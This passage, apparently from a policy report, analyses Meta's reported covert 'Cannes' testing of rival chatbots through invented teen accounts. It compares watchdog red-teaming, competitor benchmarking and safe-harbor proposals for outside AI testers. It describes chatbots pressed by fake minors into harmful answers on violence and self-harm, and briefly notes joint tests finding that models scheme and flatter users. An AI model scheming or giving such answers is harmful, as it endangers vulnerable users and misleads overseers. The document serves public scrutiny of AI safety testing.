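The testers' registered ages are also uncertain. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), the notes of a briefing by the group, says the accounts belonged to 13-year-old users. *'Happy (and safe) shooting!' AI chatbots helped teen users plan violence*, a forum post by highplainsdem, quotes a passage from CNN's story saying that one persona's age "was set as 13" on Gemini. ASIS International gives no age. The testers can't have openly registered as 13 everywhere, because Anthropic requires Claude's users to be 18 and Character.AI's minimum age in Ireland is 16. On those platforms, they probably registered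 as older and played the 13-year-old in their messages, if they mentioned age at all. Claude's good result is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a user known to be 13.

Posing as a child is hard to justify in this study, because a chatbot should refuse to help anyone plan a school shooting, and an account registered to an adult would have exposed most of the same failures. CCDH could fairly reply that school attackers are often teenagers and that chatbots should be especially careful with them. The invented plans also carried a risk, because the companies' reviewers look for real attackers. At the same briefing, CCDH said that OpenAI staff had flagged a user who later allegedly killed eight people, but that the company had not alerted the police.

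CCDH's most recent test, *Safety Not Found*, set off the three parental alerts. Researchers asked ChatGPT 30 questions from each of the four accounts, starting a new conversation every time, and judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful (41%). They then spent up to 20 minutes pressing ChatGPT on each of the 71 questions it had answered safely, which raised the total to 98 (82%). The total could only rise, because the researchers did not retest the answers they had already judged harmful. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that CCDH does not apply the method consistently across AI products.

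Publishing has had some effect. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly endangering children, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) relays CCDH's statement that *Fake Friend* is helping the state's case. This is CCDH's own assessment, but the state could not have used an unpublished report.

### Common Sense Media's tests

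In September 2025, Torney (2025), a Common Sense Media executive, told a US Senate committee that the group used "teen-modeled accounts" and worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. Involving mental health specialists is an advantage because judging a reply to a distressed teenager requires clinical as much as technical expertise.

Such judgement can reveal failures that a count of refusals would miss. Common Sense Media found, for example, that Meta AI dismissed legitimate requests for support, as well as helping to plan dangerous activities. The group publishes risk ratings and descriptions rather than a single failure rate, so its 2025 results are harder to compare with CCDH's.

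Common Sense Media repeated the approach on a larger scale when OpenAI launched its teen version of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the organization's Youth AI Safety Institute, covers more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the launch. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But testers received no alerts when they openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts. OpenAI disputed the findings. Brinsa writes that alerts did arrive on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A complete test may therefore require posing as a child for weeks.

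### Comparison with Cannes

| | *Fake Friend* | *Killer Apps* | Common Sense Media, 2025 | Cannes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Need for the disguise** | Good for the three accounts, none for the API test | Weak, since a chatbot should refuse at any age | Good, since the question was how chatbots treat teenagers | Good where a chatbot treated minors differently, weak elsewhere |
| **Public benefit** | Warned parents and may be helping a lawsuit | Showed that some chatbots refuse far more often than others | Gave parents a clear recommendation | None known |
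| **Publication of results** | Full report, with methods and prompts | Public report and news coverage | Public ratings and findings | None |
| **Burden on others** | Small: three accounts | Moderate: more than 700 responses across the chatbots | Unknown | Potentially large: over 45,000 prompts in one round |
| **Commercial interest** | No competing product | No competing product, though CNN gained a story | No competing product | Strong: Meta runs a rival chatbot |

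### Whether secrecy or rivalry matters more

Keeping the results secret damages the case for Cannes more than Meta's rivalry with the companies it tested does. If Meta had published the August 2025 results, parents and regulators would have had tens of thousands of answers from three leading chatbots, far more than any watchdog has collected. Readers would rightly have checked whether Meta had picked prompts that made its own product look good, but most people would probably have forgiven the dummy accounts. CCDH had no product to promote, yet its false accounts would have helped no one if it had never released *Fake Friend*.

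Meta's best reply is that unpublished results can still protect children. Young users would have benefited if Cannes made Meta AI safer, but there is no evidence that it did. Publishing a detailed list of failures can also show others how to repeat them. *Fake Friend* prints all 60 of its prompts and long extracts from the answers, while O'Brien and Ortutay deliberately left out the most harmful wording. But the reply only explains why Meta kept the results from the public.

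Meta kept the findings from its rivals, though it could have reported them privately, as security researchers routinely do with software flaws. If a contractor received a dangerous answer in August 2025, a real 13-year-old could have received it the next day, and only the company that ran the chatbot could fix it. Meta could fairly worry that admitting to the fake accounts would invite a lawsuit, but a lawyer or a child-safety charity could have passed on the findings without naming the source.

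It still matters whether the tester is a competitor. The Next Web reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, reviewed a sample of the prompts and described a grey zone where "safety becomes a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices". A watchdog achieves little unless companies fix the faults it finds, while a competitor can gain from those faults whether or not they are fixed, and may even prefer that they stay.

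The best defence of rivals as testers is that they have money, expertise and a strong incentive to find faults, and children benefit from safer answers regardless of who found the fault. Carmakers similarly buy and dismantle each other's cars, and customers benefit. Watchdogs aren't disinterested either. CCDH campaigns for regulation and asks for donations in its reports, and Common Sense Media announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024.

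That defence works only if the tester reports what it finds. A competitor that immediately reports a dangerous answer gives up much of the advantage of keeping quiet, which is good evidence that it cares about safety. Meta could have reported its findings at any point while Cannes was running, and there is no sign that it did.

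## Meta's claim that the testing was industry standard

AI companies routinely compare their chatbots with competitors' products, and some of Meta's rivals have publicly said so. Meta is right that benchmarking is standard, even on sensitive subjects such as self-harm. But there is no other documented case of an AI company testing a rival through accounts registered to invented children, and Meta has not offered an example. The company has also complained when journalists and state investigators posed as minors on its own products, although it objected mostly to their methods rather than to the disguise itself.

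### What Meta and Covalen said

Meta's spokesperson told WIRED that "testing and benchmarking chatbot responses" helps make them safe and suitable for users' ages, and called this "a responsible, industry-standard practice". In the statement printed in ThePrint, Meta said any suggestion otherwise "completely misunderstands how technology companies work". The spokesperson added that Meta does not use competitor benchmarking to train its own models.

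Companies have good reason to compare their chatbots' replies with those of competitors. A survey by the British organisation Internet Matters, which The Decoder cites, found that 64% of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots. Among those aged 9 to 12, 58% said they used them despite a minimum age of 13. A company with users that young has to decide what its chatbot should tell a girl who is hiding bulimia, and the right answer is not obvious. Ticong points out that competitors' replies could show when other systems refuse, when they direct a young user to help and when their safeguards fail.

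Comparing its chatbot with rivals also helps a company interpret its results. If Meta AI answers one prompt in ten badly, Meta can't tell from that figure alone whether the prompts are hard for every chatbot or its own safeguards are poor. Any improvement would reach many teenagers, because Meta puts its chatbot inside apps they already use.

However, Meta's statement leaves out everything unusual about Cannes, including the dummy accounts, the secrecy and the prompts in children's voices. Someone who read only the statement might think a few Meta employees had typed questions into ChatGPT.

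Covalen internally described the project as safety benchmarking that supplied data for "model comparison and compliance", which partly supports Meta's account. Covalen wrote this description before WIRED's story, so it was probably not an attempt to limit the damage. But a supplier has an incentive to make work for its main client sound important. "Compliance" is also vague, since it could refer to Meta's own content rules, a law or a regulator's questions.

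### What Meta's denial covers

Meta could have used the rival chatbots' replies in at least three ways:

- **Training a model** would mean feeding it the replies so that it learned to produce similar ones. Meta's denial covers this.
- **Writing internal rules** would mean reading the replies and deciding what Meta AI should say in the same situations. The denial does not cover this.
- **Measuring its own product** would mean giving Meta AI the same prompts and checking whether it did better or worse. The denial does not cover this either, and the rest of Meta's statement comes close to confirming it.

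These uses are harder to separate in practice, as an earlier project at Google shows. Business Insider reported in 2025 that contractors working on Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini, had compared its answers with ChatGPT's. They then rewrote Bard's answers to match or beat ChatGPT's, according to The Next Web. If Google trained Bard on the rewritten answers, ChatGPT influenced the result even if none of its sentences entered the training data.

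Something similar could have happened at Meta. Covalen, the firm that ran Cannes, also had annotators writing prompts and model answers for Meta AI. If those annotators saw good replies from ChatGPT, or worked from guidelines based on them, Meta AI could have learned from ChatGPT without being trained on its replies, and Meta's denial would still be literally true. There is no evidence that this happened, but Meta could remove the doubt by saying whether the people who wrote Meta AI's training examples had access to the Cannes results.

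Rivals care about this because OpenAI and Google restrict the use of their chatbots' output to develop other AI systems. But the use that rivals object to most could also be the most helpful to teenagers who use Meta AI. If ChatGPT gave a suicidal 13-year-old a better answer than Meta AI did, copying that answer would make Meta AI safer for the teenager.

### How other companies have tested their rivals

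The Bard project supports Meta's claim that companies compare their products with competitors'. In one respect it went further than anything Meta has admitted, because the contractors used ChatGPT's answers as a target while editing Bard's. Nothing reported about the project involved false identities or invented children, so it does not help Meta defend those.

Google made similar comparisons after replacing Bard with Gemini. According to internal documents obtained by TechCrunch, contractors had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide whether Gemini or Anthropic's Claude had given the better answer. The Decoder reports that they judged qualities such as truthfulness and comprehensiveness, and that Claude tended to be more safety-conscious. A Google DeepMind spokesperson confirmed the comparisons but said that Google did not use Anthropic's models to improve Gemini. Meta later said much the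 same about its own benchmarking. Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic's Claude to improve Gemini AI* reports that Google would not confirm whether it had permission to use Claude this way.

OpenAI has tested a rival on some of the same subjects as Cannes. In August 2025, the month Meta's contractors finished their large round, WIRED reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models. The comparisons covered coding and creative writing, as well as prompts about self-harm, CSAM and defamation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

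OpenAI had used a very similar defence ten months before Meta did. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* reported that OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, said it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". OpenAI can therefore hardly object to Meta comparing how chatbots handle self-harm, though it could still object to the fake accounts.

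Anthropic agreed with part of OpenAI's defence. It cut off OpenAI's access because OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5, and its terms forbid using its models to develop competing products. But Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard practice. It did not say whether OpenAI would still qualify for that access.

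This dispute is the best evidence for Meta's claim, because Anthropic accepted benchmarking as normal even though it felt wronged by a competitor. Unlike Cannes, however, OpenAI's testing used developer access, an ordinary way to send a model large numbers of prompts, and Anthropic evidently knew whose access to cut off. The three companies Meta tested could not have identified Meta and cut it off, because the accounts appeared to belong to hundreds of unrelated teenagers.

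### Testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, with permission, to find out what kinds of undesirable behaviour they were prone to. In early summer 2025, OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Both companies published their findings in August despite their quarrel over Claude.

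Publication let the tested companies and everyone else use the findings. One finding was that letting a model reason before answering did not always make it less likely to scheme (pursue a hidden goal). OpenAI said that GPT-5, released the same month, showed substantial improvements in areas such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination and resistance to misuse. Google, OpenAI and Character.AI had no such chance to respond to the Cannes results.

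However, the exercise would not have answered the question Cannes was meant to answer. Each company reached the other's models through developer access, with some safety filters relaxed to keep them from interfering with the tests. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* notes that the companies did not intend to recreate real-world situations. An ordinary developer connection has no registered birth date, so such a test can't show what ChatGPT tells a user identified as 13. Meta needed access to the consumer products, which it could have requested.

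In a joint test, a rival would probably have wanted to test Meta AI in return. Damon McCoy, a professor who served as an expert witness against Meta in New Mexico, cited internal tests in which Meta's AI chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That figure is a maximum, not an overall failure rate. A company with results like that might prefer to study its competitors without letting them study it. This is speculation, since nobody has reported that Meta considered a joint test.

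| Project | Permission | Testers' identity | Subjects | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bard against ChatGPT** | None reported | No disguise reported | Not specified | Business Insider |
| **Gemini against Claude** | Google would not confirm it | No disguise reported | Truthfulness and comprehensiveness | TechCrunch |
| **OpenAI's own comparison with Claude** | Anthropic allows benchmarking but objected to other uses | No disguise reported | Coding, writing, self-harm, CSAM and defamation | WIRED |
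| **OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests** | Yes, from both companies | Known to both companies | Included hallucination, misuse and scheming | The companies published it |
| **Cannes** | None | Invented minors | Suicide, eating disorders, sex and drugs | WIRED |

The public learned of four of these five projects from the press, so Cannes's secrecy was not unusual. Cannes differed from the others in its use of fake teen accounts and the number of its prompts about children in crisis.

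### How common covert testing is

Nobody has counted how often AI companies test one another in secret. The known cases come largely from leaked documents and people who talked to reporters, so there are probably others. Companies publish comparisons with rivals' models whenever they launch a new one, but results such as mathematics scores are not evidence that anyone opened an account in a child's name.

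Other companies have also been accused of using fake accounts on rival chatbots. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic called this an attack and said the companies were using the exchanges to train their own models, which Meta denies doing. If this is the closest precedent for the accounts used in Cannes, it does not support Meta's description of the practice as responsible.

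Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of Humane Intelligence, rejected Meta's description after reading sample prompts and a summary of the project. She said a long-running effort with "dummy accounts masquerading as children" was "outside what is usually described as 'industry standard' evaluation".

In August 2023 Chowdhury helped organise a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots fail. Meta, OpenAI and Google all supplied models. This experience makes her an informed judge of what the industry does openly, though she has a professional interest in cooperative testing and can't know everything companies do in private.

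So far, Chowdhury's view fits the evidence better than Meta's. Meta might know of similar projects that she doesn't, but it made the claim, so it should supply the examples. A practice that companies hide from one another is also hard to call an industry standard.

Her second criticism, that safety can become a cover for anticompetitive practices, is harder to assess. Studying a rival's product usually strengthens competition, because it helps a company offer something better. Meta would have harmed competition if it had, for instance, given regulators misleading results to get a rival's product restricted, but nothing like that has come to light. Copying a competitor's work in violation of its terms would be unfair to that competitor, but that is a different complaint, and Meta denies the most obvious form of such copying.

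Meta's account and its critics' account could both be true, so The Next Web goes too far when it concludes that they can't. Meta could have used the same spreadsheet to make its chatbot safer and to learn where its rivals were weak. Most companies that study a competitor want both a better product and an advantage, and the people who ordered Cannes may never have separated the two.

### The Wall Street Journal's tests of Meta

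Meta was much less welcoming when others tested its own chatbots in a similar way. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported on months of testing in which it held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and with user-created characters on Meta's platforms. The testers sometimes posed as minors. The chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users who had identified themselves as children, sometimes in celebrities' voices.

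Meta's spokesperson called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The company estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over 30 days. It also complained about people who spend hours manipulating its products into extreme behaviour.

The Cannes instructions asked contractors to do much the same to other companies' products, and at least one prompt, the fantasy about eating a neighbour's child, was further from ordinary use than anything a typical teenager would write. It is hard to see why tens of thousands of manufactured conversations with ChatGPT would be worth collecting if such conversations are worthless as evidence about Meta AI.

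Meta could reply that the Journal's tests, like the watchdogs' tests of ChatGPT, did not measure how often real users encounter the problem, and that readers may have concluded such conversations were common. It could consistently believe that these tests are useful to engineers but mislead readers when reported in headlines.

Meta's conduct supports the first half of that view. After the Journal shared its findings, Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from engaging in sexual role-play with its main chatbot. The tests had therefore found a problem Meta thought worth fixing. The findings were also public, so Meta could respond to them.

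### New Mexico's decoy accounts

Meta also objected to an undercover investigation by the state of New Mexico. The case began in 2023, when investigators from the state's justice department created a social media profile for a fake teenage girl (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* reports that they set up decoy accounts for children aged 14 and younger. Meta's platforms showed these accounts sexually explicit images and posts even when they had expressed no interest in such content. PBS reports that the investigators also documented sexual solicitations.

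The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta for misleading the public about the dangers to children and for creating a public nuisance. When the trial began in February 2026, Meta called the investigation "ethically compromised". Its spokesperson Andy Stone made several specific complaints in posts on X:

- The investigators had put photographs of real children on the decoy accounts. Stone said they had done so without consent and had used the pictures as "bait" for predators, according to *New Mexico goes to trial to accuse Meta of facilitating child predators*.
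- They had used "aged" accounts, meaning accounts that someone else had opened earlier. Stone said these were often hacked accounts that criminals had resold.
- They had delayed reporting child sexual abuse material, and had disposed of data from devices used in the investigation. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trial against Meta in New Mexico* includes both complaints.

None of Meta's complaints is about pretending to be a child as such, so it was not necessarily hypocritical that its own contractors were still posing as minors in April, two months after it made these remarks. As far as anyone knows, Cannes also avoided at least some of the faults Meta described. The contractors set up their own email addresses and accounts, and there are no reports that they used photographs of real children for their invented profiles.

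The complaint about delayed reporting comes closer to applying to Meta. Meta would have been open to the same criticism if a chatbot had sent a Cannes contractor an illegal image and Covalen had simply filed it with the other replies, but no such reply is on record.

The two projects also differed in whom they deceived. New Mexico's investigators led real adults, some of whom may have been dangerous, to believe they were contacting a child, whereas Cannes contractors wrote to chatbots. But the state was enforcing its laws, and it had to show its evidence to Meta's lawyers, a judge and a jury. Meta was studying its competitors and answered to nobody outside the company.

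### The outcome in New Mexico

Before the trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused Meta's request to exclude the undercover evidence, according to *New Mexico Accuses Meta of Egregious Harm to Children in Court Case* in Daily Citizen, which is published by the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family. His refusal allowed jurors to hear the evidence, but it does not mean he approved of every method the investigators used.

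Meta argued at trial that it had told the public about the risks and "did not deceive anyone". In March 2026 the jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties after finding that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services.

The judge then considered what Meta should have to change. In late April, the company warned that it might withdraw its platforms from New Mexico if the parties could not find a workable solution. Torrez called this a "PR stunt". In August, Biedscheid ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay a further $567 million, which will help fund state programmes (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). The two sums total $942 million.

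The New Mexico judge also ordered new protections for young users in the state, including restrictions on AI chatbots, a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 and better ways to estimate users' ages, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta has no deadline for introducing them and has said it will appeal.

The result strongly supports letting outsiders pose as children. A jury and a judge found serious failings after an investigation that began with a false profile, which Meta could have removed under its own rules. The result supports Cannes less, because the state used its evidence to force changes at the company it had tested.

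### Meta's own rules on fake accounts

Meta generally prohibits fake accounts on its own services. Facebook's terms require people to use the name they go by in everyday life, give accurate information about themselves and have only one personal account. Its content rules have also treated a false date of birth as misrepresentation. Instagram lets people hide their identity from other users but requires them to register with accurate information.

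The company has applied these rules even to the police. In November 2021, Facebook wrote to the Los Angeles Police Department to demand that it stop using fake accounts to gather information about people. In January 2023, Meta sued the surveillance company Voyager Labs, accusing it of using more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data from over 600,000 Facebook users.

Meta has a good reason to be strict about fake accounts on Facebook. A false profile on a social network can befriend people, spread lies or collect private information, and those people can't protect themselves from someone they believe is real. A dummy account on ChatGPT doesn't normally meet other users. The contractors collected a chatbot's replies, which are much less sensitive than the posts and friendships of 600,000 people. Meta can therefore defend a strict rule for Facebook without holding that every fake account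 is equally harmful.

That explanation is less convincing for Meta's own chatbot. Suppose Google had hired contractors to register on Instagram as invented 13-year-olds and send Meta AI thousands of messages about suicide, without contacting any other user. The contractors would have broken Instagram's rule on accurate registration. Meta could have closed their accounts, and it is difficult to imagine the company accepting this as standard industry practice. Its response to the Journal suggests it would at least have called the tests artificial.

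Meta has also restricted the use of its own models' output. The licence for Llama 2, released in 2023, barred people from using the model's output to improve most other large language models. Meta relaxed this restriction for later versions in 2024. Meta therefore knew the kind of rule that OpenAI and Google impose, and had once considered it reasonable.

### Meta's chatbot guidelines as a possible motive

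Meta had its own reasons in 2025 to find out how other chatbots answered children. On August 14, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. At the end of August, the company said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them.

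Much of Cannes dealt with those subjects. A company rewriting its rules on them would want to know how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI responded, which would explain why Covalen mentioned compliance. That motive would also fit Meta's denial, since the company could have based new rules on its rivals' replies without training a model on them.

The dates fit the later work better than the August round. At five minutes per prompt, a contractor with 150 prompts would have needed about 12.5 hours. Hundreds of contractors could have finished the prompts in the second half of August, but Covalen also had to plan the project, write the instructions and prepare the accounts. The round therefore probably began before Reuters published its story. The Journal's tests in April are a more likely trigger, if outside pressure played a part at all.

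Meta also knew what its own guidelines allowed before any newspaper reported on them. Its child safety staff could have worried about them for months and asked for a comparison with other companies. Or the overlap may mean very little, because suicide, eating disorders and sex are obvious subjects for a test of how chatbots treat teenagers. No published document connects the guidelines with Cannes.

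## Proposals to protect outside testers

The rules that Meta's contractors broke also bind independent researchers who look for dangers to children. A company can close the account of a researcher who breaks them, or sue. Since 2024, a group of AI researchers has asked companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish testers who follow stated rules. A standard version has existed since January 2026, but no leading chatbot company is known to have adopted it. Cannes would not have qualified, mainly because Meta kept the findings from the companies that could have acted on them.

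### How the rules affect independent researchers

A company can choose to overlook useful research that breaks its rules, but the researcher can't know in advance that it will.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers doing public-interest work had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, the image generator company, suspended the most accounts. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its model plagiarised other people's images. Such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

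According to Longpre and colleagues, the threat also leads some researchers to pick milder subjects, test text rather than images, or share their results only with close contacts. Suicide and sexual content involving minors are obvious subjects for a cautious researcher to avoid.

This evidence shows that suspensions happen and that researchers worry about them, but not how common either is. The authors drew it from informal conversations with one another and their colleagues, and withheld most details to protect people's anonymity. They acknowledge that they may have underestimated the problem because they heard only from people who had gone ahead with safety research. Their examples of legal threats come mostly from computer security and social media. The closest AI example is OpenAI's claim, in its defence against a copyright suit, that The New York Times had hacked its model.

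### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue a good-faith tester. It would waive any terms that forbid the research and treat the testing as authorised under anti-hacking law. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise the tester's account, offer an appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. Researchers need both because a company can end a study by closing an account, even if it never sues.

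Both promises would cover attempts to produce any answer that the company's usage policy forbids. In return, testers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company has opened to testing;
- report flaws promptly, and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid harming users, disrupting systems or destroying data;
- stay out of other people's data, and if they come across any, stop, report it and delete their copies.

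The company would not be the only judge of whether a tester had acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" on that question in their existing promises to security researchers. Longpre and colleagues saw this as an easy way to stifle criticism.

A company also has to distinguish researchers from criminals before it suspends anyone. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to do this. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institutions' own API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could run a transparent appeals process, preferably with outside reviewers. To test child safety, approved researchers would need consumer accounts as well as API keys.

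### From the proposal to a standard

More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, criticized Congress for encouraging companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

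*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Longpre, called for standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of all kinds of flaws and protect the people who submit them, and a way to pass each report to everyone affected.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting form along those lines. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The amount of information requested ranged from seven items to 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. A tester who found the same failure in three chatbots would have to find each company's reporting channel and fill in three different forms. With FLARE-AI, the tester fills in one form and can send it to several companies and public databases at once.

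On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a version of the safe harbor that its customers can adopt. HackerOne names *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* among the recommendations it follows. Under its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts the text promises not to sue good-faith testers, exempts them from terms that would interfere with their research, and promises to make known that they acted in good faith if someone else sues them. The company can't withdraw the protection retroactively, and HackerOne says the company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith.

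HackerOne's text does not explicitly protect testers' accounts from suspension, although that protection was half of the 2024 proposal. Adopting the text also does not change what a company's programme covers, so a company could display the safe harbor badge while its programme still excludes harmful answers to children.

### What companies promise now

HackerOne's announcement listed Anthropic among its customers but did not name any company that had adopted the new text. What the main developers offer instead is uneven:

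- **OpenAI** extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the exact scope was unclear. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying outsiders for reports of some safety problems. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but it may accept flaws that lead directly to user harm and that it can fix. The programme follows the rules of OpenAI's security programme, SecurityWeek reports, so any legal promise in those rules probably carries over.
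- **Anthropic** excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from its public programme and asks people to email them instead. Anthropic still reserves "final and sole discretion" over good faith. A May 2026 record of an older, now closed programme shows HackerOne's security safe harbor switched on and the field for the AI version empty.
- **Google** accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends reports of content violations to separate channels, according to the FLARE-AI survey.
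- **Cohere**, which sells language models to businesses, allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks on its API in 2024 if testers disclosed what they found. It made no explicit legal promise, according to the 2024 authors' online summary, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*.
- **Meta** had a safe harbor in 2024 that covered only security research. A watchdog that did to Meta AI what Meta's contractors did to ChatGPT would have fallen outside it.

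Neither the 2024 review nor the FLARE-AI survey covered Character.AI.

Several of these companies therefore accept reports of dangerous answers without clearly permitting anyone to look for them. A parent who comes across a bad reply by chance can report it safely, but a researcher who finds it by sending 500 prompts has to admit to the testing when reporting it.

Existing law does not fully protect outside testers. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the US Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. Nor can companies promise testers immunity from criminal law. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that US law forbids red teaming with CSAM, even simulated CSAM.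 OpenAI has supported a New York bill to protect responsible work on detecting and preventing such material. The UK's proposal to authorise particular testers is also limited to this problem.

### Whether Cannes would have qualified

HackerOne's text did not exist in August 2025, and none of the three tested companies is known to have adopted it since. But its conditions and those of the 2024 proposal are the best available standard for a project like Cannes.

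HackerOne's test for good faith is whether the findings serve mainly to make the tested system or its users safer. Meta told none of the three companies what it found, so it can hardly claim the work was for their users' benefit. It would have a better argument under HackerOne's older text for security research, which requires only that the work help the tested product's class. Meta AI and ChatGPT are both chatbots, so using lessons from ChatGPT to improve Meta AI might count. Meta would still have to show that it used the results this way.

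HackerOne's text protects research only if the tester reports it to the company being tested, and Cannes does not meet that condition. Under the usual 90-day timetable, Meta could have reported the August 2025 results in September and published them by the end of the year.

Meta could have found a channel for anonymous reports. OpenAI and Google did not accept them in the systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed in 2026, but the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, did. One of the 49 experts consulted on the FLARE-AI form between June and August 2025 came from Meta, though nothing suggests that this person knew about Cannes. A useful report would have needed to include the chatbot's version and how the tester reached it, and it is unclear whether the contractors' spreadsheets recorded either.

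**Limits on harm.** Cannes might meet this condition. No report describes a contractor disrupting a service or contacting a real user, and 45,000 prompts are a trivial load for companies of this size. The main unknown is whether human reviewers spent time on the invented crises.

HackerOne also requires testers to design their work to avoid harm to "individuals or the public", which could reasonably include the contractors, whose only reported protection is the wellness break. Neither text covers an employer's duties to the people who send its prompts, probably because the drafters were thinking of researchers who choose their own work.

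The contractors are not known to have seen any real user's data. Keeping the accounts' passwords in a spreadsheet was careless, but the accounts didn't belong to real people. How Covalen stored the chatbots' replies matters more, since some may have contained dangerous advice. The reports don't explain who could open the files, when they would be deleted or what a contractor should do with an illegal image. Covalen would have found little help with such images, because only one of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey gave any guidance on child sexual abuse material.

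The proposals differ on whether a competitor's testers would be protected. The 2024 proposal protects "public interest" research but judges testers by their conduct rather than by who they are, so it does not automatically exclude a rival. HackerOne gives training or duplicating a system "to create a competing product" as an example of conduct that may not be in good faith. If Meta is truthful in denying that it trains on competitor benchmarking, it avoids the most obvious form of that conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is stricter. It values outside evaluators for having no commercial or contractual ties to AI developers, a standard that neither Meta nor Covalen meets.

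### Spying and misuse

A company could use a safe harbor as a pretext to study its rivals. OpenAI can't see what happens to a reply once it is in Meta's spreadsheet, so it largely has to trust Meta to follow a ban on building competing products. Requiring testers to report flaws helps, but a rival could report a few bad answers and keep thousands of useful ones.

Competitors could reasonably face stricter conditions than watchdogs. They might have to identify themselves, hand over every prompt and reply, and let an outsider check that none of the material reached their training data. A company genuinely interested in safety would lose little by agreeing. These conditions would probably have either deterred Meta from running Cannes or turned the project into a joint test.

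The other fear is that people who want dangerous advice will pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what testers can later prove about their conduct, so someone who reports nothing isn't protected. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise rejects blanket immunity and would protect only people who disclose responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information.

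That approach works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions. If a company delays suspending a suspicious user, its chatbot may give that user a harmful answer before the company learns who the user is. Approving testers in advance would solve this, but it would give someone the power to decide who may test.

### Who gives permission

If the company decides who may test its products, it can pick its critics. OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI also selects and commissions the members of its red-teaming network, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year, CyberScoop reports. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help people get into its programmes, and that applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing back.

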